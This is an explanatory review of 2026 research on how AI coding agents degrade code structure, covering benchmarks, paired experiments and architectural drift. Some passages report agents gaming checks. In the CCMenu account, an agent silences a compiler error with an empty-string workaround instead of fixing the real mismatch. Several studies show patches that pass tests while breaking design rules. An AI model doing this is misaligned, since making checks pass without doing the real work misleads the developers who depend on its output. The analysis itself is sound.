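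The cleaner code worked less often. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the standard prompt but at only 18 with the anti-slop prompt. That probably exaggerates the loss, because the tests carry over and one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. Counting only the tests for each new feature, GPT 5.5 fell from 55 checkpoints to 47, while GPT 5.4 did slightly better with the anti-slop prompt. The researchers list a single run for each model and prompt, so chance could explain some of these differences.

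Orlanski noticed a similar trade-off when comparing models. GPT 5.4 improved on every measure of code quality compared with earlier OpenAI models, but it failed more tests. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. With the standard prompt, GPT 5.5 had the lowest erosion and verbosity of the 15 models, and it passed every test more often than any other model.

Orlanski and colleagues conclude that the prompts give the code a better start but don't slow its decline, which averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Quality improved from start to finish only for GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. But a better start can make a large difference. At 1.3 points per checkpoint, GPT 5.5's erosion would take more than 20 checkpoints to rise from 0.21 to 0.49, its average with the standard prompt, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight checkpoints. Combining such a prompt with occasional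 scheduled cleanup might keep the code in reasonable condition, although nobody has tested this on SlopCodeBench.

### Newer models

The newest model in the paper was GPT 5.5. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, that includes later models. In November 2026, it listed 34 runs. These did not include the latest flagship models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but did include their immediate predecessors. "Effort" in the table is how much reasoning the model is set to do.

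| Model | Effort | Passing every test | Passing the new tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 28.1% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
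| GPT 6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Verbosity has mostly fallen, with the best recent models scoring about half as high as Claude Opus 4.7. The share of duplicated lines has also fallen, from 9% for Opus 4.7 to about 2% for GPT 6 Astra and for Opus 5.5 at its higher setting. GPT 6 Sol is the exception, with duplicates making up 20% of its lines at extra-high effort.

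Erosion has not fallen consistently with newer models. It fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but every later OpenAI model on the leaderboard scored worse than GPT 5.5. Anthropic's models improved, though much of that may be due to higher effort settings. Opus 5.5 scored 0.70 at medium effort, not much better than Opus 4.7, and 0.50 at extra-high effort, which cost four times as much per checkpoint. GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6 Sol also produced less erosion at the higher setting. More reasoning seems to help an agent keep its functions small, but three models are a small sample, and the software that ran GPT 6 Astra also changed between its two runs.

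Some of the lower erosion scores on the leaderboard don't reflect progress. The lowest, 0.28 for GPT 5.4, matches the paper's anti-slop run, but the leaderboard doesn't label it as one.

The verbosity scores need more caution than the erosion scores because their calculation seems to have changed, so comparisons are safe only within one version of the table. GPT 5.5's verbosity was 0.269 in an earlier copy of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* and 0.319 in November, while its erosion stayed at 0.494. An early post by Orlanski gives Opus 4.5 a verbosity of 0.932 under a different definition.

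Even within the November version, two figures conflict. The leaderboard lists 83% of GPT 6 Astra's lines as matching a wasteful pattern, but verbosity, which by definition includes all such lines, is only 0.16, or 16%. At least one of the two columns must therefore measure something other than its stated definition. The fall in verbosity is probably real, because duplication also fell, but the 0.16 is not enough to conclude that Astra writes more concisely than people do.

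The number of fully correct checkpoints has hardly changed, which is surprising given how much AI models have improved at other programming tasks. GPT 6 Astra passed every test at 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT 5.5. Progress may be slow partly because the hidden tests cover edge cases the specifications don't spell out, so an agent can fail by making a sensible choice that the test's author didn't have in mind. The researchers reviewed every problem to confirm that it was solvable and that the tests matched the specification, but they haven't shown that a skilled person would score much higher.

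### Whether earlier features keep working

Passing every test is hard partly because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply. GPT 5.5 passed all the tests for the new behaviour at 55 checkpoints but passed every test at only 29. At the other 26, the new feature worked but some older behaviour failed its tests.

In some of these cases, the agent probably broke an old feature while adding the new one. In others, the feature had never worked properly. A test failure is inherited if a test of earlier behaviour already fails in the code a later task starts from. If the agent misses an edge case at the second checkpoint, nobody tells it, and the same test may keep failing until the end. Orlanski told Snorkel AI that models rarely go back to look for such mistakes because they assume that anything already broken isn't their fault. The totals don't show how many of the 26 were inherited.

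Across the 15 models, programs passed all tests of their core features at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. The cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. Later checkpoints may be harder, so neither trend shows that the state of the code was the cause.

In *EvoClaw* (2026), Deng, Chen and colleagues tested agents on long sequences of changes to established open-source projects, where the agents start from code that people wrote. They chained the agents' work across 98 milestones from the projects' histories. According to Orlanski and colleagues, pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. This suggests that agents have difficulty keeping software working over many changes in established projects too, not only in small programs they designed themselves.

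*SWE-CI* (2026), by Chen, Xu and colleagues, also takes its tasks from public repositories and carries the agent's earlier changes forward. It studies maintenance under continuous integration, the practice of merging changes often and testing each one automatically. Orlanski and colleagues caution that models may have seen later versions of public projects during training, which would give them an unfair advantage. They also object that the tasks draw on tests or on a reference solution, which can reveal part of the intended design.

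EvoClaw and SWE-CI are closer than SlopCodeBench to how most companies would use an agent, because most companies already have a codebase. But in an established project, people have already made the big design decisions, so an agent's own bad decisions have less chance to make its later work harder. EvoClaw also scores only whether the code passes its tests, so an agent could do well on it while adding a thirteenth "if" to the shop's pricing function.

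### Small programs and no reviewer

SlopCodeBench gives agents no test results or review comments, and they build each checkpoint on the previous one even if it failed. The standard prompt also says that only solving the specification matters, which gives agents no reason to refactor. In a real team, failing tests would block many of these changes, and a reviewer would probably object to a main function long before it reached 240 lines. Quality could therefore decline much more slowly in a supervised codebase.

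The tests would miss most of the structural decline, and a reviewer who saw only the diff could easily miss the copied function in circuit_eval. Instructions alone can remove much of the mess, as the quality prompts show, so the results with the standard prompt probably exaggerate the problem for teams that give their agents detailed guidelines.

The benchmark's small scale could make erosion look worse or milder than it would be in a large project. The programs start from nothing and reach a few thousand lines, so one overgrown function can dominate the erosion score. In a large codebase, the same function would barely affect it. But eight checkpoints are very few compared with the thousands of changes made to a busy project in a year. Over that many changes, the decline might level off once the worst functions are too unwieldy to extend, or it might continue. Orlanski calls the benchmark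 "a very good proxy" for how people will use these models, not an exact match.

There is one account of a longer trial, from HumanLayer, which sells tools for working with coding agents. *Dex Horthy*, the Agentic AI Foundation's profile of HumanLayer's founder, describes how the team let agents build a system for three or four months with little supervision, deliberately leaving questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover from it. The system grew to 30,000 to 40,000 lines, with four processes that communicated through a tangle of different channels, and the company eventually abandoned all of it.

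Horthy also ran newer models on six SlopCodeBench problems with 30 checkpoints. Claude Fable and GPT Sol each passed every test at ten checkpoints, and every model accumulated defects as the problems went on. He warns that the sample is too small to be conclusive. He also has a stake in the result, because HumanLayer's business depends on teams wanting to supervise their agents. The abandoned codebase is more persuasive than these benchmark results because the company bore the loss, but it is a single case with no comparison, and a human team that left its questionable code in place for four months might also have had to start again.

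## Whether worse structure makes later work harder

A decline in structure would matter little if agents worked as well in tangled code as in tidy code. SlopCodeBench can't show whether they do, because the harder later tasks alone may explain why agents' success fell.

A paired design avoids this problem. Researchers run the same agent on the same task, with the same tests, starting from two versions of one program. People made the preceding change in one version, and an agent made it in the other. Any consistent difference in success must therefore come from the inherited code. Two teams published experiments of this kind in 2026. In both, agents' success rates were between five and six percentage points lower when they started from agent-written code, but the teams disagree about the cause.

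### Rewriting a function, then extending it

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built the CodeThread experiment in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* from four benchmarks of real changes to GitHub projects. Each benchmark problem contains a bug report or feature request, the code as it stood at the time, and tests that fail until someone makes the change. They deleted the bodies of the relevant functions, kept the names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite the bodies from a description. They then gave the original request to the same agent twice, once with the developers' functions in place and once with the agent's.

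In the online shop, an agent would first rewrite the general discount function, then add student discounts to both its own version and the developers' version.

The rewritten functions had to pass the tests that the original code passed. They also had to fail the tests for the later request, because passing them would mean the agent had already done the second task. Patel and colleagues started with 1,377 problems, but only about half passed this filter for GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Their main comparison uses the 406 problems that passed for all four models. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on agent-written code. The last row pools the benchmarks.

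| Benchmark | Problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Two of the exceptions, Claude's gain on FeatBench and GPT-5's gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, are differences of only one problem each. Some losses are small too: GPT-5's 12.5-point loss on FeatBench is only two problems. Overall, GPT-5 solved 187 of the 406 problems with each version. The four models together solved 51.2% of the problems when starting from human code and 45.8% when starting from agent code.

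The average loss was largest for refactoring, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at about four. Each model attempted each version only once, so luck decided many individual results. In the full data, which include problems that only some models qualified for, an agent succeeded with one version and failed with the other in 454 cases. It succeeded with the human version in 64% of these cases and with the agent's version in 36%. The human version's share is well above the half one would expect if the two versions were equally good.

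### What complexity scores missed

Patel and colleagues then tried to predict which version would win when the results differed. When the agent's rewrite changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that the human version would win were 1.83 times as high (95% range 1.15 to 2.92). Cyclomatic complexity, nesting and the size of the rewrite didn't help predict the winner.

In one C program, the developers' function for moving part of a server cluster returned zero when it failed, which signalled the calling code to stop. The agent's version searched the error message for certain keywords and, if it found one, printed the message and carried on. This passed the existing tests, but the agent left the behaviour in place when it later built on its own version, and the test for the new task failed. In another program, the agent added a "disabled" setting to an option on a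 web page, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. All nine tests for the next task failed because they needed the dialog box.

The C example resembles Harding's complaint that AI tools write code that hides its errors. But such changes explain only part of the loss. Patel and colleagues used an AI model to look for causes in 262 cases where only the human version succeeded and the agent's rewrite had changed something beyond style. The altered behaviour remained fully in place after the agent's second edit in 86% of these cases, but it caused the failing test in only 21%. In most of the other cases, the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong.

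The tests for the later task may also have favoured the developers' code, because the developers wrote them with their own functions in mind. An agent could fail by handling bad input in a different but sensible way. In a real project, though, other parts of the program may depend on the old behaviour even if no test covers it.

I don't think the experiment shows that complexity is harmless. On average, the agents rewrote three or four functions in one or two files, and people had already chosen the function names, inputs and file layout. An agent had little opportunity to create anything like the 240-line main function in SlopCodeBench. The estimate for cyclomatic complexity is also very imprecise, with a 95% range for the odds ratio of 0.53 to 1.61, partly because the analysis included several measures of size and complexity that tend to rise together.

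### Failures that agents inherit

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents through three changes instead of two. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from the histories of 50 Python projects. In each episode, the agent makes all three changes in order, building on its own earlier work. It also makes the second and third changes starting from code where the project's developers made the earlier changes. They ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two AI models each. This gave 1,996 pairs of results for the later changes, with one result in each pair from each starting point.

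Both kinds of run start the first task from identical code, so any difference there is chance. The runs that would later use the agent's own code did 1.8 points better on that task. On the later tasks, they did 5.6 points worse than the other runs (95% range 4.1 to 7.2), and they did worse in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

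These figures measure only whether the agent solved the new task. If the tests from earlier tasks must also pass, the success rate falls from 33.6% to 19.6%. In two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing some of those earlier tests when the agent started the new task. The table separates these inherited failures from the other cases.

| State of the agent's code before the new task | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code |
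|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All earlier tests pass and the new task isn't already solved | 619 | −1.1 points | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The 1.9% is so low partly because, in this experiment, nobody tells the agent about the old failures or asks it to repair them, and it can't see the tests. The loss on the new task alone is more informative. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next task may have lacked something it needed. But agents still did 4.4 points worse when the inherited code ran but gave wrong answers.

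In one of the projects, a program that reads diffs, an agent had to add a function that accepts a diff as a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the program could read it like a file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. Starting from the developers' code, the agent used the same wrapper and passed. Starting from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting, which left the same bug in two places.

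When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the new task wasn't already solved, agents did 2.7 points better at passing the new and old tests together if they started from their own code rather than the developers', with a 95% range from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. On the new task alone, they did 1.1 points worse, with a range from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code that passes the earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' code, but a modest disadvantage on the new task is still possible.

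The work didn't take noticeably more effort either. When agents passed every test from both starting points, they typically used about 3% more tokens starting from their own code, which could be due to chance. The exception was OpenHands, which used 19% more.

Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift". This advice goes further than their evidence. Half of the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines of Python, and a typical change, as the developers wrote it, altered 17 lines in one file. After two changes of that size, nearly all of the structure is still the developers' work.

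Their exploratory analysis also gives a slight hint that structure matters. Among tasks the agent had failed when starting from the developers' code, it was more likely to succeed when starting from its own code if its earlier change had been simpler. But there were only 53 such successes, and with 24 associations tested, about one would look significant by chance. None of the properties they measured, including complexity, predicted the 36 cases in which the agent's own code led to failure.

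### Why the two experiments disagree

CodeThread also required the agent's code to pass the existing tests, but agents still lost about 5.5 points. That loss is outside the range Pan and colleagues found for new tasks when the inherited code passed, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

The difference may come from the tests. In SWE-Maintain, the earlier tests checked the behaviour the agent had just tried to add. CodeThread relied on the projects' existing tests, which may not check how the rewritten functions handle unusual input. If they don't, an agent could change the error handling without failing a test. The later tasks in CodeThread also depended on the rewritten functions, whereas more than a quarter of those in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier changes.

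The choice of models may also matter. GPT-5 showed no overall loss in CodeThread, and SWE-Maintain used newer models, though neither team tested the strongest ones now available. Models may also have seen the developers' code during training, which would make that code easier for them to extend. Pan and colleagues argue that such exposure would have produced a loss even when the agent's code passed every earlier test, and they found no loss in those cases. The concern is greater for CodeThread because many of its problems come from older, better-known benchmarks.

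Ordinary per-change testing would prevent many of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain, so the 14-point loss mostly shows the effect of skipping those tests. The smaller loss in CodeThread is more worrying for a team that already tests each change, because the code had passed its tests and still made the next task harder.

Neither experiment can show what happens after hundreds of changes. SWE-Maintain's loss grew from the second task to the third, but two points don't establish a trend, and the growth could just as easily come from more inherited failures as from worse structure. Both experiments also used codebases that people designed. A direct test of the claim that structure no longer matters would give agents the same long series of tasks in tidy and tangled versions of one program, with identical behaviour.

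### Whether agents break untidy code more often

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) compared tidy code with untidy code from different programs. They scored 5,000 short Python programs, written by people for programming contests, using CodeHealth, a measure sold by the company CodeScene. The score runs from 1 to 10 and falls when a file has problems such as deep nesting or complicated functions. CodeScene calls a file healthy if it scores at least 9, and half of the programs did.

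The researchers asked AI models to make each program cleaner without changing what it does. They then ran the contest's tests and counted a program as broken if it failed any of them.

| System | Healthy programs broken | Other programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |
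| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

The five mid-sized models broke healthy programs 15% to 31% less often than unhealthy ones, and these differences were statistically significant. The differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were not, but the researchers tested these two on only 1,000 programs each to save money. Sonnet's reduction was 17%, within the range of the mid-sized models. Untidy code may therefore still affect better systems in the same proportion, with so few mistakes overall that the absolute difference is small.

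Claude Code also avoided mistakes by attempting less. It mostly renamed variables and tidied formatting, and about two-thirds of the programs it didn't break kept the same CodeHealth score.

Two other explanations could account for some of the gap. Untidy programs give a model more to fix, and larger edits create more chances for error. Among the programs that still worked after its edits, Sonnet improved the score of 82% of the untidy ones but only 58% of the healthy ones. Harder contest problems may also need more complicated solutions, which would be easier to break even when well written. Borg and colleagues limited the programs to 60–120 lines, which removes most of the effect of length but not the effect of difficulty.

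CodeHealth also poorly predicted which individual programs a model would break. Predictions based on CodeHealth, program length and how predictable the text was to each model were only slightly better than chance, although CodeHealth was the most useful of the three. The lead authors work for CodeScene, which benefits if companies believe that its score shows where AI is safe to use. Contest programs are also a strange test of maintenance, since people write them to get a correct answer quickly and nobody expects to extend them.

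The experiment is still evidence against the stronger claim that code structure makes no difference to agents. Smaller models, at least, are more likely to break code that people find hard to read.

### Developers who inherit AI-assisted code

People may depend on structure more than agents do because they read more slowly and remember less. The best controlled evidence on how people cope with AI-assisted code is *Echoes of AI*, the two-stage experiment by Borg and colleagues that found no significant difference between AI-assisted and unassisted code. The first group of developers changed the search in a small recipe application to account for time, and the second group changed it to account for cost.

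The 40 people who inherited AI-assisted code finished the second task in a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the 35 who inherited unassisted code. That difference could be due to chance, since its 95% range runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The researchers had wanted 128 people for this stage, and with 75 they could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Nearly half of all participants took breaks or stopped partway through, so many of the times are their own estimates.

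The final programs were nearly identical in quality, with average CodeHealth scores of 8.49 for those built on AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the others. Tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

The AI-assisted and unassisted programs had almost the same CodeHealth before the second developers touched them, at 8.3 and 8.4. The experiment therefore suggests that the first developers' AI tools hadn't made the code noticeably worse. It doesn't show how the second developers would have fared with worse code, so it isn't evidence that people can work equally well in good and bad code.

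The inherited code seems to have influenced what developers wrote next. Some AI-assisted versions checked the search text and the time in one condition, and the next developer often added cost as a third check. New complex conditions like this appeared in 18% of the programs built on AI-assisted code, compared with 3% of the others. Developers also made an already complex function worse in 55% of the AI-assisted group and 31% of the unassisted group.

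But some differences favored the developers who inherited AI-assisted code. They were more likely to remove a complex function altogether (20% compared with 9%) and less likely to pass many simple values from one function to another, which CodeScene counts as a fault. The researchers compared many kinds of fault in small groups, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

The first stage partly supports the researchers' warning about code volume. Nobody working without AI added more than 660 lines, while four people with AI added more than 2,000. One of them added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large library. The two largest contributions had the highest CodeHealth scores, but an average score per file doesn't measure how long a newcomer needs to find the important parts of a much larger program. Borg and colleagues found no clear pattern to support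 their suspicion that people who inherited more code felt less productive.

Most of the evidence that bad structure itself slows people down comes from records of real projects. CodeScene's earlier studies found more defects and longer development times in files with low CodeHealth, and He and colleagues estimated that extra complexity reduced later output in projects that adopted Cursor. These correlations are hard to interpret because the most difficult parts of a program tend to be both complicated and slow to change, whoever wrote them.

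### When copies cause harm

Researchers were debating whether duplicated code is harmful long before they studied AI-assisted development. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009) searched commercial and open-source systems for copies of code that had come to differ, and checked whether the differences were faults. Inconsistent changes were very common, and the team found 107 faults linked to them in five systems, according to *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016).

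Clones can add work even when nobody makes a mistake. *How much is a clone* (2010) points out that developers have more code to inspect and often have to repeat a change in every copy. Lozano and Wermelinger compared functions that contained clones with functions that didn't and concluded that having a clone may increase the effort of changing a function.

In *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, Kapser and Godfrey (2008) reply that developers often copy code for good reasons. For example, a team can try out a risky feature in a copy of the affected code without changing the working version. *Toward an Understanding of Software Code Cloning as a Development Practice*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that up to 71% of the clones it examined in the Apache web server and the spreadsheet program Gnumeric could be considered good for maintainability. That figure rests on a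 judgement about each copy's purpose and covers only two systems.

A separate study by Rahman, Bird and Devanbu found that most bugs had no significant association with clones. This is compatible with the faults that Juergens and colleagues found, because clones can cause a hundred serious faults and still account for a small share of the bugs in a large system. The 2016 study found faults in 17% of the inconsistent clones in three Java systems. Whether that rate is high depends on how often similar code that nobody copied contains faults.

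Separating harmless copies from dangerous ones resolves most of the dispute. *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (Godfrey and Kapser, 2021) recommends that before removing a clone, teams consider what the developer intended, how risky the clone is and what has been done to limit the risk.

That defence is weaker for many of the clones that agents create. A developer who copies a subsystem for an experiment knows that there are two versions and why. When an agent writes a second function for reading numbers because that is the quickest way to finish a task, the team may not know that the copy exists, and a later developer who finds it may find no design reason for it.

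Agents can find exact copies quickly, but copies with different wording are harder to find. An agent that corrects a tax rule in one place might also see the other copy and leave it unchanged. Ma and colleagues saw similar behavior when agents opened existing functions and then wrote their own versions anyway. Researchers could measure this by planting the same fault in several copies of a function, reporting it in one of them, and counting how many the agent repairs.

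## Architectural drift

The experiments on inherited code were too short to show what happens to a program's design over hundreds of changes, and there is little direct evidence on this. In single patches, agents often break design rules that no test covers. But the main causal study of whole projects found no clear increase in structural faults six months after developers began using agents.

### Four reasonable shortcuts

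Suppose the online shop has three layers. The interface layer draws the web pages, the business layer applies rules such as discounts, and the data layer reads and writes the database. The designers wrote one rule, which is that the interface must never call the database directly. To show a price, the checkout page calls the pricing module in the business layer, which calls the data layer. The team can then redesign the page without changing the discount rules, or switch databases without changing the page.

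Over the next year the shop's owners make four requests, and each time a developer or an agent makes the smallest edit that works.

| Request | Shortcut | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Show "3 left in stock" at checkout | The page reads the stock table directly | Checkout on the data layer |
| Round all prices the same way | Pricing imports the page's rounding function | Pricing on checkout |
| Add a discount for bank transfers | Pricing reads the payment choice from the page's form | Pricing on checkout, again |
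| Show how much the customer saved | The page reads the discount table and repeats the calculation | Checkout on the data layer, again |

All four features work. But adding a new payment form now breaks pricing, and changing the discount calculation makes the page show the wrong savings. The team can no longer change the two modules separately.

The tests still pass because they compare results, and the page shows the same stock figure however it gets the data. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out that two patches can produce the same output in different ways, and the output alone doesn't show which way the team wanted. Each task in the benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026) includes a natural-looking fix that passes the functional test but fails a separate test of a requirement from code review.

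A reviewer might not object either. The diff for the rounding change shows one import (a line that lets a file use code from another) and one call, and reusing an existing function looks like good practice. The import is a problem only because the page already depends on pricing, and the line that shows this is in a file outside the diff. The written rule covers only calls from the interface to the database, so it doesn't rule out this import. Perry and Wolf would classify the direct database reads as erosion and pricing's reliance on the page as drift.

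### How to measure drift

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare a program's imports with its written rules. In the shop, this would catch the stock notice but miss both of pricing's links to the page, because no rule forbids them. A tool that reports only new links between modules would also miss the savings message, because checkout already depended on the data layer by then.

Import checks also miss other kinds of connections between modules. In the test programs generated for *Theory of Code Space* (2026), about two-thirds of these connections were imports, and the rest included calls and data flows. The programs had five kinds of design constraint, including forbidden dependencies and a required sequence of processing steps. A program can violate the required sequence without any forbidden imports.

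A tool can find cycles without written rules by checking whether imports lead back to where they started. The rounding change creates a cycle because checkout depends on pricing and pricing now depends on checkout. The bank-transfer discount tightens that cycle, but the number of cycles stays at one. The stock notice creates no cycle, although it breaks the only rule the designers wrote down.

Coupling measures count how many other modules each module depends on, and how many depend on it. One common score combines the two:

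instability = outgoing dependencies ÷ (outgoing + incoming dependencies)

In the shop's intended design, checkout scores 1, pricing 0.5 and the data layer 0, so each dependency points to a more stable module. After the four changes, checkout and pricing both score 0.67, so the scores no longer show which should depend on the other. But high coupling isn't always a fault. Hundreds of modules may depend by design on the one that records errors.

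Another measure is how often files change together in the version history. If eight of the last ten commits to pricing also changed the checkout page, the two are probably linked, even if neither imports the other. Both might contain the same tax rate, for example. This measure detects a link only after it has begun to cause extra work, and it depends on how developers and agents group edits into commits. An agent that puts unrelated edits into one commit makes unrelated files look linked.

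### When the intended design is missing or untrue

Cycles and coupling describe a program's actual structure, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, note that measuring erosion properly requires comparison with an intended architecture, which is not available for open-source projects at scale.

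Instruction files for coding agents are a partial substitute, because developers often describe the architecture in them. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, searched such files in 3,346 open-source projects and found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule. They could check only about half of these rules, partly because many named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder. Their import checker also missed violations of five rules in a sample of 40 that it had reported as intact.

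Of the 184 rules checked, at least 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, usually by older code. One project told agents not to use a certain data-format library in its business code, which already imported it 107 times. These rules describe the architecture a team wants, so a violation doesn't show that the code has drifted from an earlier design. The code may even be moving towards the design the team wants. Another project banned an interface library it was removing, and the rule still counted as broken even though forbidden imports fell from 132 to 74.

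An AI model can check some rules that an import checker can't. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested models on written design decisions from 109 open-source projects. The best models were more than 90% accurate overall. They struggled with unstated intentions and interactions between several modules, and the shop's problem with pricing and checkout involves both.

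### Patches that pass tests but break design rules

Reviewers often state design rules that nobody has written down elsewhere. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,787 such constraints from review discussions in six projects and linked them to 495 issues for agents to fix. Three AI models then voted on whether each patch complied.

In one issue from the web framework Django, a database search returned duplicate results. A developer first fixed it by adding a command that removes duplicates. The fix passed every test but failed with the PostgreSQL database, and the project withdrew it. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different fix. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro proposed the withdrawn fix, which also passed every test.

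More than a third of each agent's patches violated at least one applicable constraint. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to compliance, with an association no higher than 0.12 for any agent on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Telling agents about the relevant constraints lowered the violation rate by at most about six percentage points.

These results show that tests are a poor guide to compliance with the design, but they don't show that agents comply less than people. The constraints come from reviewers' comments on earlier pull requests, so human developers' first drafts presumably broke many of them too. The constraints also cover more than architecture, including error handling. The AI judges agreed with human experts only about 81% of the time.

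Newer models have the same difficulty. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of engineering constraints, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 43.6% of the tasks but satisfied every listed constraint on only 19%. The 19% figure may be too harsh, because the list includes lower-priority items that another instruction overrides.

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, tested an explicit layering rule. Agents built the server side of a blogging site from scratch, sometimes with no structural requirements and sometimes with four required layers, a specified database and a specified way of accessing it. A program scanned every import to check the order of the layers, and separate tests checked whether the site worked. Among the more capable combinations of agent and model, the share of these tests passed was on average 30 percentage points lower with all the requirements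 than with none.

That fall often comes from data problems rather than layering problems, since faulty database code was the leading cause of failure. The experiment also tested four combinations with the layering rule alone. GPT-5.2's score fell from 78% to 49% and Kimi K2.5's from 85% to 71%, but MiniMax M2.5 did slightly better with the rule in both agents that ran it. Each of these scores is based on only 12 runs. The results suggest that some agents are worse at writing working code within a prescribed structure, which could tempt a hurried team to drop the structure.

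### An agent's additions to CCMenu

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) shows in detail how an agent can degrade a design without crossing any layer boundary. Doernenburg used agents to extend CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of automated software builds. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, and he asked for the same functions for GitLab, a similar service.

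Both services accept an access token, a string that identifies the user, but many requests work without one. CCMenu's existing code therefore marks the token as optional, and the compiler makes programmers handle the case where it is missing. The agent marked it as required in all the new GitLab request functions. When later code called one of them without a token, the compiler reported an error. Doernenburg pasted the error into the chat, and the agent changed the later code to pass an empty string when it had no token.

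The program then compiled and more or less worked, but the codebase now had two ways to represent a missing token, and every call to these functions needed the same workaround. The agent had removed the compiler error without fixing the real mismatch behind it. The right fix was to make the token optional by adding one question mark to the function's declaration.

The agents also repeated the same code for building URLs in several places instead of using the existing functions. The copies often left out an option that developers use for testing. An agent once proposed a cache that the program didn't need.

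Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote. The empty string came from an older setup, the editor Windsurf with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 later needed less correction, though he still didn't consider its code high quality. An experienced developer caught these problems, but someone less attentive might have merged them. The problems wouldn't necessarily add a cycle or a forbidden import, so most measures of drift would miss them.

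### Systems that agents built

When an agent builds a whole system, there may be no intended design to drift from. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture Without Architects* that agents choose frameworks, databases and module boundaries in seconds and leave no record of their reasons. As an illustration, they had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three prompts. The results ranged from 141 lines in two files to 827 lines in six files with a database. Some of that growth is unsurprising because the longer prompts asked for more features, but a team that approved only the prompt might not realise that the system included a database.

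In *State of Software 2026* (2026), Software Improvement Group, a company that sells software assessments, rated three systems built with AI. It found that the two AI wrote alone, the web browser project FastRender and a C compiler written by Claude, had weak architectures. OpenClaw, which people helped develop, came much closer to what the company expects of a system that can evolve. The three programs are too few and too different to show whether human involvement made the difference.

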